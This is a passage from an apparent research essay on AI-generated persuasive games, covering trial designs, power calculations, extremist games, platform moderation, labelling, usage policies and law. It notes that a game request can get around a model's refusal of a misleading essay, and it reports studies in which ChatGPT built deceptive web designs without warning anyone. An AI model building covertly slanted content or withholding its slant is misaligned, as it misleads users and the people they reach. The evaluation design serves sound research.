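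Finally, evaluators may ask the wrong questions afterwards. Persuasion studies often ask how much people support a policy, but a game about a system may first change their beliefs about cause and effect. Someone could finish the crime game supporting the police as much as before but believing that youth services achieve very little. That belief might only matter a year later, when the council proposes closing a youth centre. The Czech game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans gives this concern some support, because it had a lasting effect on answers to specific questions, which a follow-up questionnaire with only general questions would have missed.

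### The case for relying on text

Text is already hard for other formats to beat. No persuasive game has matched Hackenburg and colleagues' AI conversations in a comparable test, and in the small PersuLab experiment the game usually did worse than the chatbot. If conversation is a model's most persuasive format, testing it gives a rough upper limit on how persuasive the model's games could be. A cautious company could then test text alone and assume that games are no more persuasive.

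Research on video also suggests that a richer format adds less to persuasion than people expect. In 2021 Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to watch political videos, read detailed transcripts of them, or see neither. People who watched a video were more likely to believe the events in it had really happened. But across many messages and groups of people, the videos changed attitudes only slightly more than the transcripts did.

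OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o's voice are older and less direct evidence. The model was no more persuasive than human speakers, either in recorded clips or in spoken conversations. This gave OpenAI little reason to think that a voice made the model unusually dangerous. But the tests can't show whether the model persuades people more by talking than by typing, because they compared it only with human speakers. The model was also far weaker than those available in late 2026.

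There is some evidence on the other side. The talking characters in Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's study and the headset in Herrera and colleagues' study both influenced some choices more than text did. This suggests that text tests can underestimate particular effects, especially on behaviour, but neither study shows that text is a bad guide overall.

The video and voice results are most relevant to AI-generated scenes, which also add sights and sounds to a message. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a game's or simulation's rules, because a video and its transcript make the same claims in the same order, whereas a player can test a policy, watch it fail and try another. Jacobs and colleagues' experiment on cotton picking suggests that this kind of trial and error can matter, but not that rules can change political views more than a good chatbot can.

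Defenders of text tests can also argue that persuasion is largely a general skill. Making a convincing game about crime requires knowing the subject, anticipating players' doubts and choosing an example they will believe. Debating requires the same abilities. If so, the models that do best in conversation should also make the most persuasive games, and evaluators could rank models without testing games.

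Text tests are also easier to standardize, because evaluators can give every model the same topics and the same number of exchanges. In a game test, a model may get a low score because of a bug or confusing controls, even though a persuader who fixed the bug could get a much better result. A badly designed game test could therefore be more misleading than none at all.

Monitoring use after release, which OpenAI prefers, could also help because it doesn't require predicting every format in advance. It works best when people keep using the model through OpenAI's own service. If a campaign asks the model for a game's code once and puts the finished game on its own website, OpenAI can see the request but not the players, and the request may look harmless.

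### What would decide between the two cases

Text scores are a useful proxy for persuasion through games if they rank models in roughly the right order and games don't have much larger effects than conversations. Suppose model A shifts opinions by 12 points in conversation and by 4 through the games it makes, while model B shifts them by 8 and 3. A text test would rank the models correctly and overestimate the danger of their games, which errs on the side of caution. But if model B's games shifted opinions by 10 points instead of 3, a company that only released models scoring below 9 on a text test would release B even though its games exceed that limit.

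Researchers would need results from several models to tell these situations apart, because with only one they couldn't check whether skill at one format predicts skill at the other. They would also need to measure beliefs about causes and let people play long enough to discover the rules. If games still had smaller effects than conversations under those conditions, and the same models did best at both, there would be little reason to test games separately just to measure persuasive strength.

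That result would not settle whether safeguards work. If a model refuses to write a misleading essay but will build a game with the same message, a persuader can use the game to get around the refusal, so even a weakly persuasive format is a problem. Evidence that models treat the two requests alike would remove much of this concern. Without it, a model's record of refusing to write harmful essays is a poor guide to which games it would agree to make.

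## How could interactive persuasion be tested?

To test whether AI-made games persuade people, researchers could randomly assign about 1,000 adults to five groups and compare their opinions afterwards. The closest existing experiment is Alavi and colleagues' PersuLab study, which compared an essay, a chatbot and a game. It did not include a group that received no message or a version of the game with different rules. A separate test, without participants, would check whether AI models build slanted games when asked.

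### Five groups

Suppose the subject is whether a town library with spare money should open for longer or buy more books. An AI model makes an essay, a chatbot and a game, all arguing that longer opening hours attract more visitors. In the game, the player runs the library for ten months and splits 10 points each month between hours (h) and books (k). The rule is

visits = 100 + 6h + 2k

A fourth group plays the same game with the 6 and the 2 swapped, so that books work better. Both games use the same captions and pictures, so the captions can't favour either side. The essay and chatbot state the figures that players of the favourable game can discover for themselves. The fifth group plays an unrelated puzzle for about as long and gets no message about libraries.

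| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Favourable game vs no message | The game's whole effect, including its subject, pictures and rules |
| Favourable game vs reversed game | The rules |
| Reversed game vs no message | Whether the game can push people away from the claim |
| Chatbot vs essay | Being able to ask questions and answer back |
| Favourable game vs essay | Playing instead of reading the same figures |
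| Favourable game vs chatbot | Whether a test of conversation alone would underestimate games |

Suppose average support for longer hours is 50 out of 100 with no message, 56 after the favourable game and 54 after the reversed one. Swapping the rules changed support by only 2 points, so most of the 6-point shift came from something the two games share, such as a cheerful picture of the library at night, or from players guessing what the researchers wanted. Without the reversed game, the team would have attributed all 6 points to the rules.

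Reversing a rule is better than removing it, because removing it can also change how hard the game is. *The effect of procedural rhetoric and narrative content* used an alcohol board game in which a busy social life reduced the character's health points in some versions but not in others. The 149 students found the game harder with the health penalty (2.36 versus 1.71 on a four-point scale), so any difference in persuasion might have come from the difficulty, though their intentions to limit their drinking were almost identical, at 4.66 and 4.62 out of 7. The two library games avoid this problem because they are equally easy to win.

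Any single game may also be unusually good or bad. Alavi and colleagues generated twenty essays on each topic and gave each reader one at random. Researchers could do the same with games, but they would have to check each one for bugs.

### Equal facts or equal time?

In PersuLab, all three formats contained the same five facts, but the average game lasted 13 minutes and the average chatbot conversation less than 10. Researchers can hold either the facts or the time constant, and their choice may determine which format appears most persuasive.

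Suppose that when each presents five facts, the chatbot shifts opinions by 3 points and the game by 5. If both instead get 12 minutes with no limits on content, the chatbot makes 30 claims and shifts opinions by 9 points, while the game still shifts them by 5. The game is then more persuasive per fact, even though the chatbot is more persuasive in the same amount of time.

Matching on facts is the right way to test whether play adds anything to information, but matching on time is more relevant to risk, because a real persuader has no reason to limit a chatbot to five facts. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI made about 37 claims per conversation. The library trial could match on facts and, if money allowed, add a sixth group that uses an unrestricted chatbot with the same time limit as the game. Essay readers will finish early, so they should do an unrelated task before the final questions to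 keep the text from being fresher in their minds when they answer.

### What to measure

The main outcome is participants' attitude toward longer hours. They rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after the intervention, in a question hidden among others about local services.

The team should also test what players believe about causes by asking how many extra visits a library would get if it spent more on opening hours, and how many if it spent more on books. Players should answer once for the library in the game and once for real libraries. Those who answer correctly for the game but differently for real libraries have understood the argument and rejected it, while those who answer incorrectly for the game didn't take it in. The team couldn't distinguish these two groups by asking only about attitudes.

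To make the choice real, participants could split £1 between two funds, one for opening hours and one for books, and the team would pay the money accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to measure donations.

Questions about persuasive intent should come last, because they may make people suspicious. Jacobs developed a ten-item questionnaire about playing persuasive games that includes recognition of persuasion. But general questions can miss what players noticed. In a pilot of the alcohol game, 17 of 19 players said it contained an argument. In the main experiment, players gave the game similar ratings for how much of an argument it contained, whether or not its rules expressed that argument. The pilot tested only one version, so those 17 people may have been responding to the story. Asking players of both library games to write down the argument they think their game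 contained would be more informative.

Even with a well-chosen question, testing whether players notice persuasion may require many participants. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one group used a covert chatbot and another used an ordinary one. Each group rated how much its chatbot tried to persuade them, and the covert chatbot's rating was only 0.13 points higher out of 5. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 960 people per group, so a smaller trial that found no difference couldn't show that players had failed to notice the persuasion.

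Finally, the team should contact everyone again after about four weeks. In an experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A memory quiz would help distinguish forgetting the facts from changing one's mind. PersuLab's quiz included two questions about information nobody had seen, which discouraged guessing.

### What did each player actually see?

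Two people can play the same game and see different evidence. An even split gives 140 visits in both versions, so a player who never changes the split misses the lesson. The crime game also gives the same result in both versions when the split is even.

Chance can also mislead players. Suppose the game adds random weather. In the favourable game, putting 3 points into hours should bring 132 visits, and putting in 7 should bring 148. If good weather adds 8 visits when the player puts in 3 points and rain removes 13 when they put in 7, they see 140 and 135 visits. They may conclude that books work better than hours, although hours work better in this version of the game.

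The software should therefore record every choice, result and random event, so the team can calculate the difference between hours and books that each player saw. If a language model runs the game live, the team also needs the full text and the exact model version. A pilot can show whether players usually encounter the lesson. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone to hear their covert chatbot's argument, but only a third had done so after five weeks. They had to add an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to raise that share.

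Comparing players who saw which policy worked with players who didn't could mislead, because people who experiment with different budgets may be more curious or more open to new ideas. A safer method is to take the difference between the randomly assigned groups and divide it by the share of players who tried enough budgets to see which policy worked. If support differs by 3 points between the two games, and that share is 60% in each, the difference among those players is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points. This assumes that swapping the rules had no effect on the other players, which is reasonable because they saw the same words and pictures whichever game they played. Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation and found an effect of 0.07 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of their assignment, so rare exposure was only part of the reason that covert persuasion was weak.

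The computer assigns the weather at random, so the team can use it as another check. They can compare people who made the same opening choice but saw different results. If those who saw longer hours do well because of lucky weather end up more in favour of longer hours, that is good evidence that the results themselves persuaded them.

### How many people?

For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs approximately

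people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and detecting a small one of 0.2 requires 392. With 14 people per group, about as many as PersuLab had, a trial could reliably detect only effects of at least √(15.7 ÷ 14), or 1.06.

A trial needs far fewer participants if it asks for their opinions beforehand. Much of the variation in final answers comes from differences in people's starting views, and the analysis can remove that part. If r is the correlation between people's first and last answers, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, that factor is 0.51, so the trial needs about half as many people.

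| Effect (d) | No adjustment | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 47 | 32 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 294 | 200 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,178 | 801 | 565 |

A sample of 1,000 people, in five groups of 200, is enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in attitudes if people's answers before and after correlate at r = 0.7. Adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the sample needed for the £1 choice only if those answers also predict how people will split the money. If the team treats four comparisons as equally important and sets a stricter significance threshold for each, it needs about 42% more people.

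Reversing the rules also reduces the number of people the study needs. If the favourable rules raise opinions by 0.1 and the reversed rules lower them by 0.1, the two games differ by 0.2. The team can detect that difference with 392 people per group before adjustment, instead of the 1,570 it would need to compare either game with no rules.

Detecting the effect at follow-up takes more people if the effect has faded. If an effect of 0.5 shrinks to 40% of its original size, or 0.2, the required number rises from 63 to 392. An effect that started at 0.2 would shrink to 0.08 and require about 1,250 people per group even with the adjustment. A trial of 1,000 people could measure the immediate effect of a modestly persuasive game but would probably miss what remained a month later.

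### Effect per player and reach

Trial participants play the game because they are paid to. Outside a trial, most people would ignore it, so its effect on a population depends on both how many people finish it and how much it persuades them.

Suppose a campaign can contact a million people. If 10% read a short text and move 1 point, the total movement is 100,000 points. If 1% finish a game and move 5 points, the total is 50,000. The text produces twice as much movement overall, even though the game is five times as persuasive per person who finishes it. To match the text, the game would need 2% of people to finish it or a 10-point effect on those who do.

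Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content tends to vary far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer. A team that measures only persuasiveness could therefore miss most of what determines a game's impact.

Measuring that impact directly would be impractical because the game's effect, averaged over the million people, is only 0.05 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 0.002, and the formula gives about 3.9 million people per group. It is much easier to send links to randomly chosen people, count how many finish the text or the game, and combine those figures with the effects from the trial.

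The combined estimate will be wrong if people who choose to play differ from people who are paid to play. To check, the team could ask participants which format they prefer before assigning them one at random. It could then estimate the game's effect on people who would have chosen a game.

### Would a model build the game?

The trial measures how games affect people. A test of the models would measure which requests they carry out and whether they disclose any slant in what they build.

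Tests of interactive persuasion could follow the method of an earlier study of websites. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models design 15 parts of a shopping site, such as sign-up forms and deal banners. They used three sets of instructions and repeated each combination six times, which produced 1,080 designs. Of these, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design, meaning a feature that steers users against their own interests. Instructions to pursue business goals, such as maximising sales, raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points compared with no such instructions. The definition was broad enough to cover brightly coloured buttons meant to encourage clicks, so the 55.8% includes some fairly mild cases.

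For games, the team could make three kinds of request on each of ten topics. A plain request might be for a game about library budgets. A one-sided request would be for a game in which longer hours always work better, and a deceptive request would add an instruction to present that game to players as a neutral simulation. The team would repeat the one-sided and deceptive requests for the opposite side and make every request six times, for a total of 300 requests per model. No participants would play these games, so the team should include openly political topics and check whether each model treats both sides alike.

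Measuring the slant is easier in a simple game than on a web page. Chen and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed at first and had to write a handbook of definitions, whereas software can play the library game with all eleven possible budgets and record which policy wins.

A policy may always win because the evidence favours it rather than because the model is biased, so the team should also ask the model directly what the research shows. If it answers that the evidence is mixed, but hours win in all six library games it builds from plain requests, its games are more one-sided than its answers.

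Tests should score disclosure to the person who requested the game separately from disclosure to its players. A model could warn a campaigner that the figures in a game are invented but not tell the players. Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, had 20 people use ChatGPT to make shopping pages and then improve them with neutral requests, such as getting more people to buy a shoe. All 20 websites contained deceptive designs, five on average, and ChatGPT never warned about them. Only four participants raised concerns. Newer models may behave differently.

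The team should score the model's first reply before asking it to explain its choices. Chen and colleagues asked for an explanation in the same prompt as the design, which helped them identify intentions such as creating urgency. In a disclosure test, however, asking for an explanation might prompt a model to mention a slant it would otherwise leave out.

### Consent and debriefing

Before agreeing to take part, participants need to know that they will use AI-generated material, that it may argue for a point of view and that some of its figures may be invented. Telling them which side it favours would bias their answers to the questions about persuasive intent. PersuLab's participants knew that the content was AI-generated and that they could withdraw at any time, and an ethics board approved the study.

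A harmless subject makes it easier to justify withholding the rest. A participant who wrongly believes that books attract more visitors than longer hours is unlikely to be harmed. The alcohol experiment carried more risk, so its researchers gave participants information about addiction and contact details for local support groups. But few people have strong feelings about library budgets, so the library trial would probably overestimate how much a similar game could change opinions about immigration. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because many Americans have no firm view on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

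Debriefing should be specific. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) used a general warning that language models may present information selectively, and a fuller one that added which way the AI was instructed to push people. The library team could go further by showing participants both formulas and letting them play the other version.

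Debriefing people straight after play would ruin the four-week follow-up, but waiting leaves some of them with a false belief for a month. With a subject this mild, an ethics board might accept the delay if the consent form mentions it. The team should ask about hours and books again after the debriefing. If players still believe the invented figures, debriefing doesn't work well enough, and the team should not repeat the experiment with vaccines or an election.

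## What could limit its misuse?

Moderators already have some experience with propaganda games, because extremists were making them decades before generative AI. Moderators can recognise swastikas and slurs fairly easily. Developers who drop the symbols but keep the message are harder to deal with, and an argument that exists only in a game's rules is even harder to spot.

### Extremist games

Thompson and Lamphere-Englund's *30 Years of Trends in Terrorist and Extremist Games* (2024) catalogued 155 extremist and hate games and mods (altered versions of existing games) for GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology. It classed 101 as far right, 24 as jihadist, one as far left and 29 as other. In 12 of those 29, the player is a mass shooter, usually at a school. Twenty of the 155 dated from 2024, more than from any earlier year, although the search ended that August.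 The real total is higher because the researchers searched mainly in English and excluded anything built inside Roblox or Minecraft. GNET's *Playful Extremism* (2026) describes Roblox games that recreate the Islamic State's caliphate.

A few of these games convey their message through their rules. In KZ Manager, from around 1990, the player runs a concentration camp. According to *Gamifying Extremism* (2024), by the security company Nisos, public opinion falls if the player kills too few prisoners, and the player then loses.

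The Austrian studio KVLT Games is an example of how developers adapt to moderation. Its first game, Heimat Defender: Rebellion (2020), came from a far-right German group, and its players kill anti-fascists and confront Angela Merkel and George Soros, as VICE's *A German Far-Right Group Is Trying to Recruit Kids* reported. The group claimed over 8,000 downloads in the first 24 hours, according to GNET (2020). Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, restricted the game in September 2020, and in December German authorities put it on their index of media harmful to minors.

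The studio released its next game, The Great Rebellion, on Steam in February 2024. *The Frontlines of Extremist Games Reach Beyond the Games Themselves* (Abrams and Stern, 2026) describes it as "more covert". Its bosses represent gay and Black people, vaccines and AI fact-checkers. Nisos thinks the studio replaced open ideology with satire and memes to avoid moderation, and notes that the game was still on sale that September. But this compares two games released more than three years apart, and the disguise did not work everywhere, since Niche Gamer's *The Great Rebellion banned on Steam in Germany* reports that Steam blocked the second game in Germany too.

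### Do these games persuade anyone?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of the effects of playing a game made by extremists. In *Playing for Hate?*, Robinson and Whittaker argue that such games mostly reinforce the beliefs of people who already sympathise, because the games are full of references that outsiders wouldn't understand. This is plausible, but they infer it from the games' content, and they themselves complain that researchers have studied the content of extremist propaganda far more than its effect on audiences.

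In the closest experiment, people who played the commercial shooter Counter-Strike expressed more prejudice against Arabs than people who played a golf game, according to Kill Screen. This was true even when the terrorists in their version were Russian. The players may have been reacting to the theme of terrorism, since the Russian version had no Arab enemies.

Recruitment through games also looks less common than headlines suggest. Dolan (2026), in *Video games aren’t major engines for extremist radicalization, new research suggests*, describes a survey of 395 gamers in India. About 34% had ever encountered a recruitment attempt by the far right and 31% by the far left, and very few had agreed to join. Those who reported more far-right contact also scored higher on hostile sexism, but a single survey can't show which came first. The survey asked about recruiters people met while playing,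 not about games made as propaganda.

Audiences for these games are often small. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund cite an estimate that The Great Rebellion sold 5,800 copies on Steam, with a range of 2,900 to 8,700. But many more people may watch videos of a game than buy it, so sales may understate its reach.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an extremist game built mainly by generative AI, but extremists do use AI for parts of games. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund found mods that used it to replace female voices or write new dialogue, including for the role-playing game Baldur's Gate 3. The closest case is described in Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026), about an early-stage project to build a Nazi language model and connect it to a gaming environment. That account relies on one analyst's LinkedIn post and includes no evidence that anyone has played the result. Small projects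 can easily escape notice, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Platform review

Steam has been permissive. In 2018 its owner, Valve, said it would allow everything except illegal content and "straight up trolling", according to FinalBoss. Sixteen of the 155 catalogued titles were on Steam in 2024.

Review works best on material that a person or a filter can recognise at once. In 2020 Steam removed seven far-right games by one studio after a public outcry, mainly because it considered them trolling. Players can also report a game before it is released. *A Russian propaganda game about Hostomel has appeared on Steam* (Taran, 2026) describes a campaign of mass complaints against a game that showed Russia's invasion of Ukraine from the Russian side. But mass complaints reflect anger, so an honest but unpopular game could attract them too.

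Filters that look for known material are easy to get round. The developer of Fursan al-Aqsa, a shooter whose hero is a Palestinian fighter, told players to turn off the music before posting videos, which leaves the gameplay unchanged, because YouTube would identify the songs as terrorist material. Makers of AI images use similar methods. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) found that jihadists' AI-made pictures largely avoided gore, while far-right users put real terrorists in cute or banal scenes, which made the content harder for companies to detect.

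Thompson and Lamphere-Englund recommend hashing, in which platforms store a digital fingerprint of each banned file and block any copy that matches. This catches re-uploads of old games. But with the usual kind of hash, changing one number in a game's code produces a new fingerprint, and AI can make such variants very easily.

A game can also change after it passes review. Fursan al-Aqsa came out in 2022. An update in November 2024 added a mission named after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and another in October 2026 made one of the attack's planners a playable hero.

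Banned games rarely disappear, either. More than 50 of the catalogued titles were free to download from the Internet Archive.

### AI labels

Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. It rewrote the rule in January 2026, and the new version clearly covers anything "consumed by players", such as pictures, sound and writing, according to *Why Are Games Hiding Their Blatant AI Usage* (Plunkett, 2026). Developers no longer have to disclose their use of coding assistants, according to Acta Verum.

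That exemption makes sense for shoppers who dislike AI art, but it leaves a gap for persuasive games. If an AI model writes the rules of the crime game and a person draws the pictures, the developer apparently doesn't have to disclose anything, even though the AI built the argument.

The label is also too common to work as a warning. Acta Verum reports that 7,818 games released on Steam in 2025, about one in five, disclosed using AI. Nearly all of them presumably have nothing to do with propaganda. Plunkett complains that many other games obviously contain AI images but don't disclose them, so honest developers are more likely to label their games.

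Labelling games as AI-generated might not weaken their influence, even if everyone did it. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably make them less persuasive. A label such as "a political campaign paid for this game" might reduce a game's influence more, because players would learn about a motive rather than how the game was made.

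### AI developers' usage policies

AI companies can refuse to help make a game, or close the account of someone who makes one. Their policies on politics differ. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy banned political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had relaxed a similar ban a month earlier, and prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted particular voters. Under those versions, a campaign that used the companies' AI to make an openly one-sided game about its crime policy would have broken OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's. Disguising the game as a neutral simulation would have broken both companies' rules.

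These policies are easier to enforce when a language model runs the game live than when it writes the code once, because the model's developer can stop a live game by cutting off access. They are hard to enforce against someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, and the FuehrerLLM project suggests that committed extremists would prefer to have their own model. The policies are more likely to deter a campaign or an advertiser with a reputation to protect.

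### Reading the code

Reviewers may find an argument in a game's code that doesn't appear in its text. For example, one mod in Thompson and Lamphere-Englund's catalogue lowers the chance that women become politicians or generals in the strategy game Total War: Rome II. A screenshot would look normal, but anyone who compared the mod's files with the original's could find the changed number.

A new game has no original to compare it with, so reviewers have to work out which strategies its rules reward. Testing all 11 budgets in the crime game is easy, but if the player sets a budget in each of ten rounds, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, ways to play. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 random playthroughs would still have a 37% chance of missing an event that occurs in one in 1,000. AI models that read code could narrow the search by pointing out rare events and unusual numbers.

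A game can be accurate even if one policy always wins, as vaccination would in a game about measles. A platform that rejected every such game would reject a lot of good teaching material. Reviewers therefore need to compare each game's rules with outside evidence, and on contested subjects such as policing they will disagree about what that evidence shows.

Code review reveals the least when the rules stay on the developer's server, or when a world model generates the scene and there are no written rules to read.

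### Publishing the assumptions

Designers could show players the rules a simulation runs on. In 1997 the sociologist Sherry Turkle described a teenager whose rules for playing SimCity, a city-building game, included "Raising taxes always leads to riots". The girl had no way to tell whether this was true of real cities or only of the game. Turkle wanted simulations that would help players challenge their built-in assumptions.

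The crime game could do this with a page that shows the formula and the sources of its numbers, and lets players change those numbers. Seeing the result reverse when they do so is probably a better defence than a general warning that the game simplifies reality, though researchers would need to test this.

Letting players adjust a model's numbers doesn't let them change its structure. *Parable of the Polygons*, a 2014 web simulation by Vi Hart and Nicky Case, shows how mild preferences about neighbours can produce segregated neighbourhoods. Users can vary the strength of those preferences, but they can't add house prices or discriminatory lenders. In the crime game, players could set the effect of patrols to any level and still never see the harm done by wrongful arrests. Many players will also keep the default settings.

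A dishonest designer could refuse to publish an assumptions page, or could fill one with invented sources. These pages would be more useful if public funders required them, or if they were the norm for schools and newspapers, because players could then treat a missing page as a reason for doubt.

### European law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

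An immersive scene that tricks people out of their savings could meet all these conditions, and Recital 29 of the Act mentions virtual reality, which shows that lawmakers had such scenes in mind. Political persuasion fits the conditions less well. Suppose a deceptive game makes players 5 points more favourable to police patrols. Regulators would have to show that this changed what people did and that significant harm was likely to follow. A randomised trial could provide evidence of the game's effect on a group of players, but regulators could not tell which individuals voted differently because of it.

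The ban also may not cover some finished games. It applies to AI systems, which the Act defines by their ability to infer how to produce outputs. A game whose characters run on a language model contains an AI system, but the crime game only applies a fixed formula, so it probably isn't one, even if an AI wrote it.

The Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Amendments passed in 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to add the marks. The Act allows a lighter disclosure for deepfakes in clearly artistic, satirical or fictional works, so that the disclosure doesn't spoil the work, and many games would qualify. These requirements don't oblige anyone to disclose that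 the rules of a game or simulation are slanted.

The Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so they will face stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight. These rules would be the most relevant to an AI-run campaign game, but the 2026 amendments postponed them until December 2027.

Other European rules already apply to extremist games. Germany's index restricts distribution whether or not AI was involved, and an EU regulation lets national authorities order platforms to remove terrorist content. Both depend on someone recognising the content as extremist.

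### Games as speech in the United States

American law gives games much stronger protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "video games communicate ideas—and even social messages", partly through the player's interaction with the virtual world. This claim is much the same as Bogost's, and the Court treated it as a reason to protect games from regulation.

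California relied on studies that linked violent games to aggression, but the Court's majority objected that they showed correlation rather than causation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of other media. A law against manipulative political games would face the same objection and have even less evidence to support it. It would also restrict political speech, which American courts protect especially strongly.

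Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but he warned against assuming that games are just like books and expected them to become far more realistic. Better evidence that immersive experiences influence people in unusual ways could therefore matter in a later case.

Governments can still prosecute fraud and incitement to imminent violence, so free speech law would not protect a game that cheats players out of money. Valve, as a private company, can also refuse games that Congress couldn't ban. But a government may make the game itself, as with the White House Arcade.

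### Training people to resist

Another approach is to prepare players through "inoculation", which gives people a weakened dose of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. The best-known example is Bad News, a browser game released in 2018 by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden with a Dutch media organisation. The player spends about 15 minutes building a fake-news empire and earns badges for six techniques, such as impersonation, stirring up emotion and spreading conspiracy theories.

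In the first large study of the game Bad News, about 15,000 players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing than before. The study had no control group. Ratings of true headlines hardly changed, but the test included only two, both about very well-known events. In later experiments with a control group that played Tetris, Bad News still lowered people's trust in false headlines.

Critics asked whether players had become better judges or just more suspicious. Suppose someone rates true headlines at 5 out of 7 and false ones at 3 before playing. If the ratings afterwards are 5 and 2, the person has become better at telling them apart. If they are 4 and 2, the gap is still 2 points and the person has only become more suspicious of both. A study that reports only the ratings for false headlines would count the same 1-point drop as a success in both cases.

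In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using a method that measures people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from their tendency to call headlines false. The games made players more likely to call any headline false, but did not improve their ability to tell true from false when the headlines were comparable.

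Supporters of inoculation have since produced contrary evidence. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025), a team that included van der Linden, applied the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Their sample is much larger, but it covers videos as well as games, so it can't show whether Bad News itself works. Other research suggests that adding practice with feedback improves players' discernment. The benefit fades over a couple of months unless researchers keep testing people, which seems to act as a reminder.

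LLMimic, a roughly 15-minute tutorial by Fan and colleagues, teaches people about the AI instead of the message. Players take the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy example answers and choose the replies that earn the most reward. As they do this, they see how a model learns to use emotional appeals.

Researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then met an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without giving a reason, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. Those who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Among those who watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the AI that gave no reason. If the average reduction in odds applied to that request, about 22% would have agreed after playing LLMimic.

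The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower odds and a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold. The study used imaginary money and had no follow-up. Players rated their own understanding of AI more highly, but this didn't predict who resisted, so it isn't clear why the tutorial worked.

LLMimic raises the same question about suspicion as Bad News, because it made both the charity and the scam less persuasive. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, LLMimic players offered the charity more than the control group did ($72 versus $63) and the scammer less ($43 versus $61). Those averages leave out everyone who refused, so the groups may no longer be comparable. The hotel results don't suggest better judgement either, since players rated the hotel assistant as more truthful although it was quietly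 promoting certain hotels.

*Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* reports a 291-person trial of a training game about how extremist recruiters choose, befriend, isolate and pressure their targets. Players became better at recognising manipulation in invented WhatsApp messages and more confident in their ability to do so.

Such games can also have unintended consequences. The British government's counter-extremism programme funded a game for pupils aged 11 to 18 that included a character called Amelia, who held anti-immigration views. According to The European Conservative's *British Right Mocks Attempt To Paint “Every Teenager” as Extremist*, people then used AI to turn Amelia into a mascot for the views the game was meant to warn about.

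None of these trials tested resistance to a slanted game. Knowing how fake headlines work may not help someone notice that a game's formula favours police patrols. Researchers could let people play both versions of the crime game, show them the two numbers that differ, and then give them an unfamiliar game about another subject. That game should be honest for half of the participants and rigged for the rest. If both groups distrust their game equally, the training has only made people suspicious of games.
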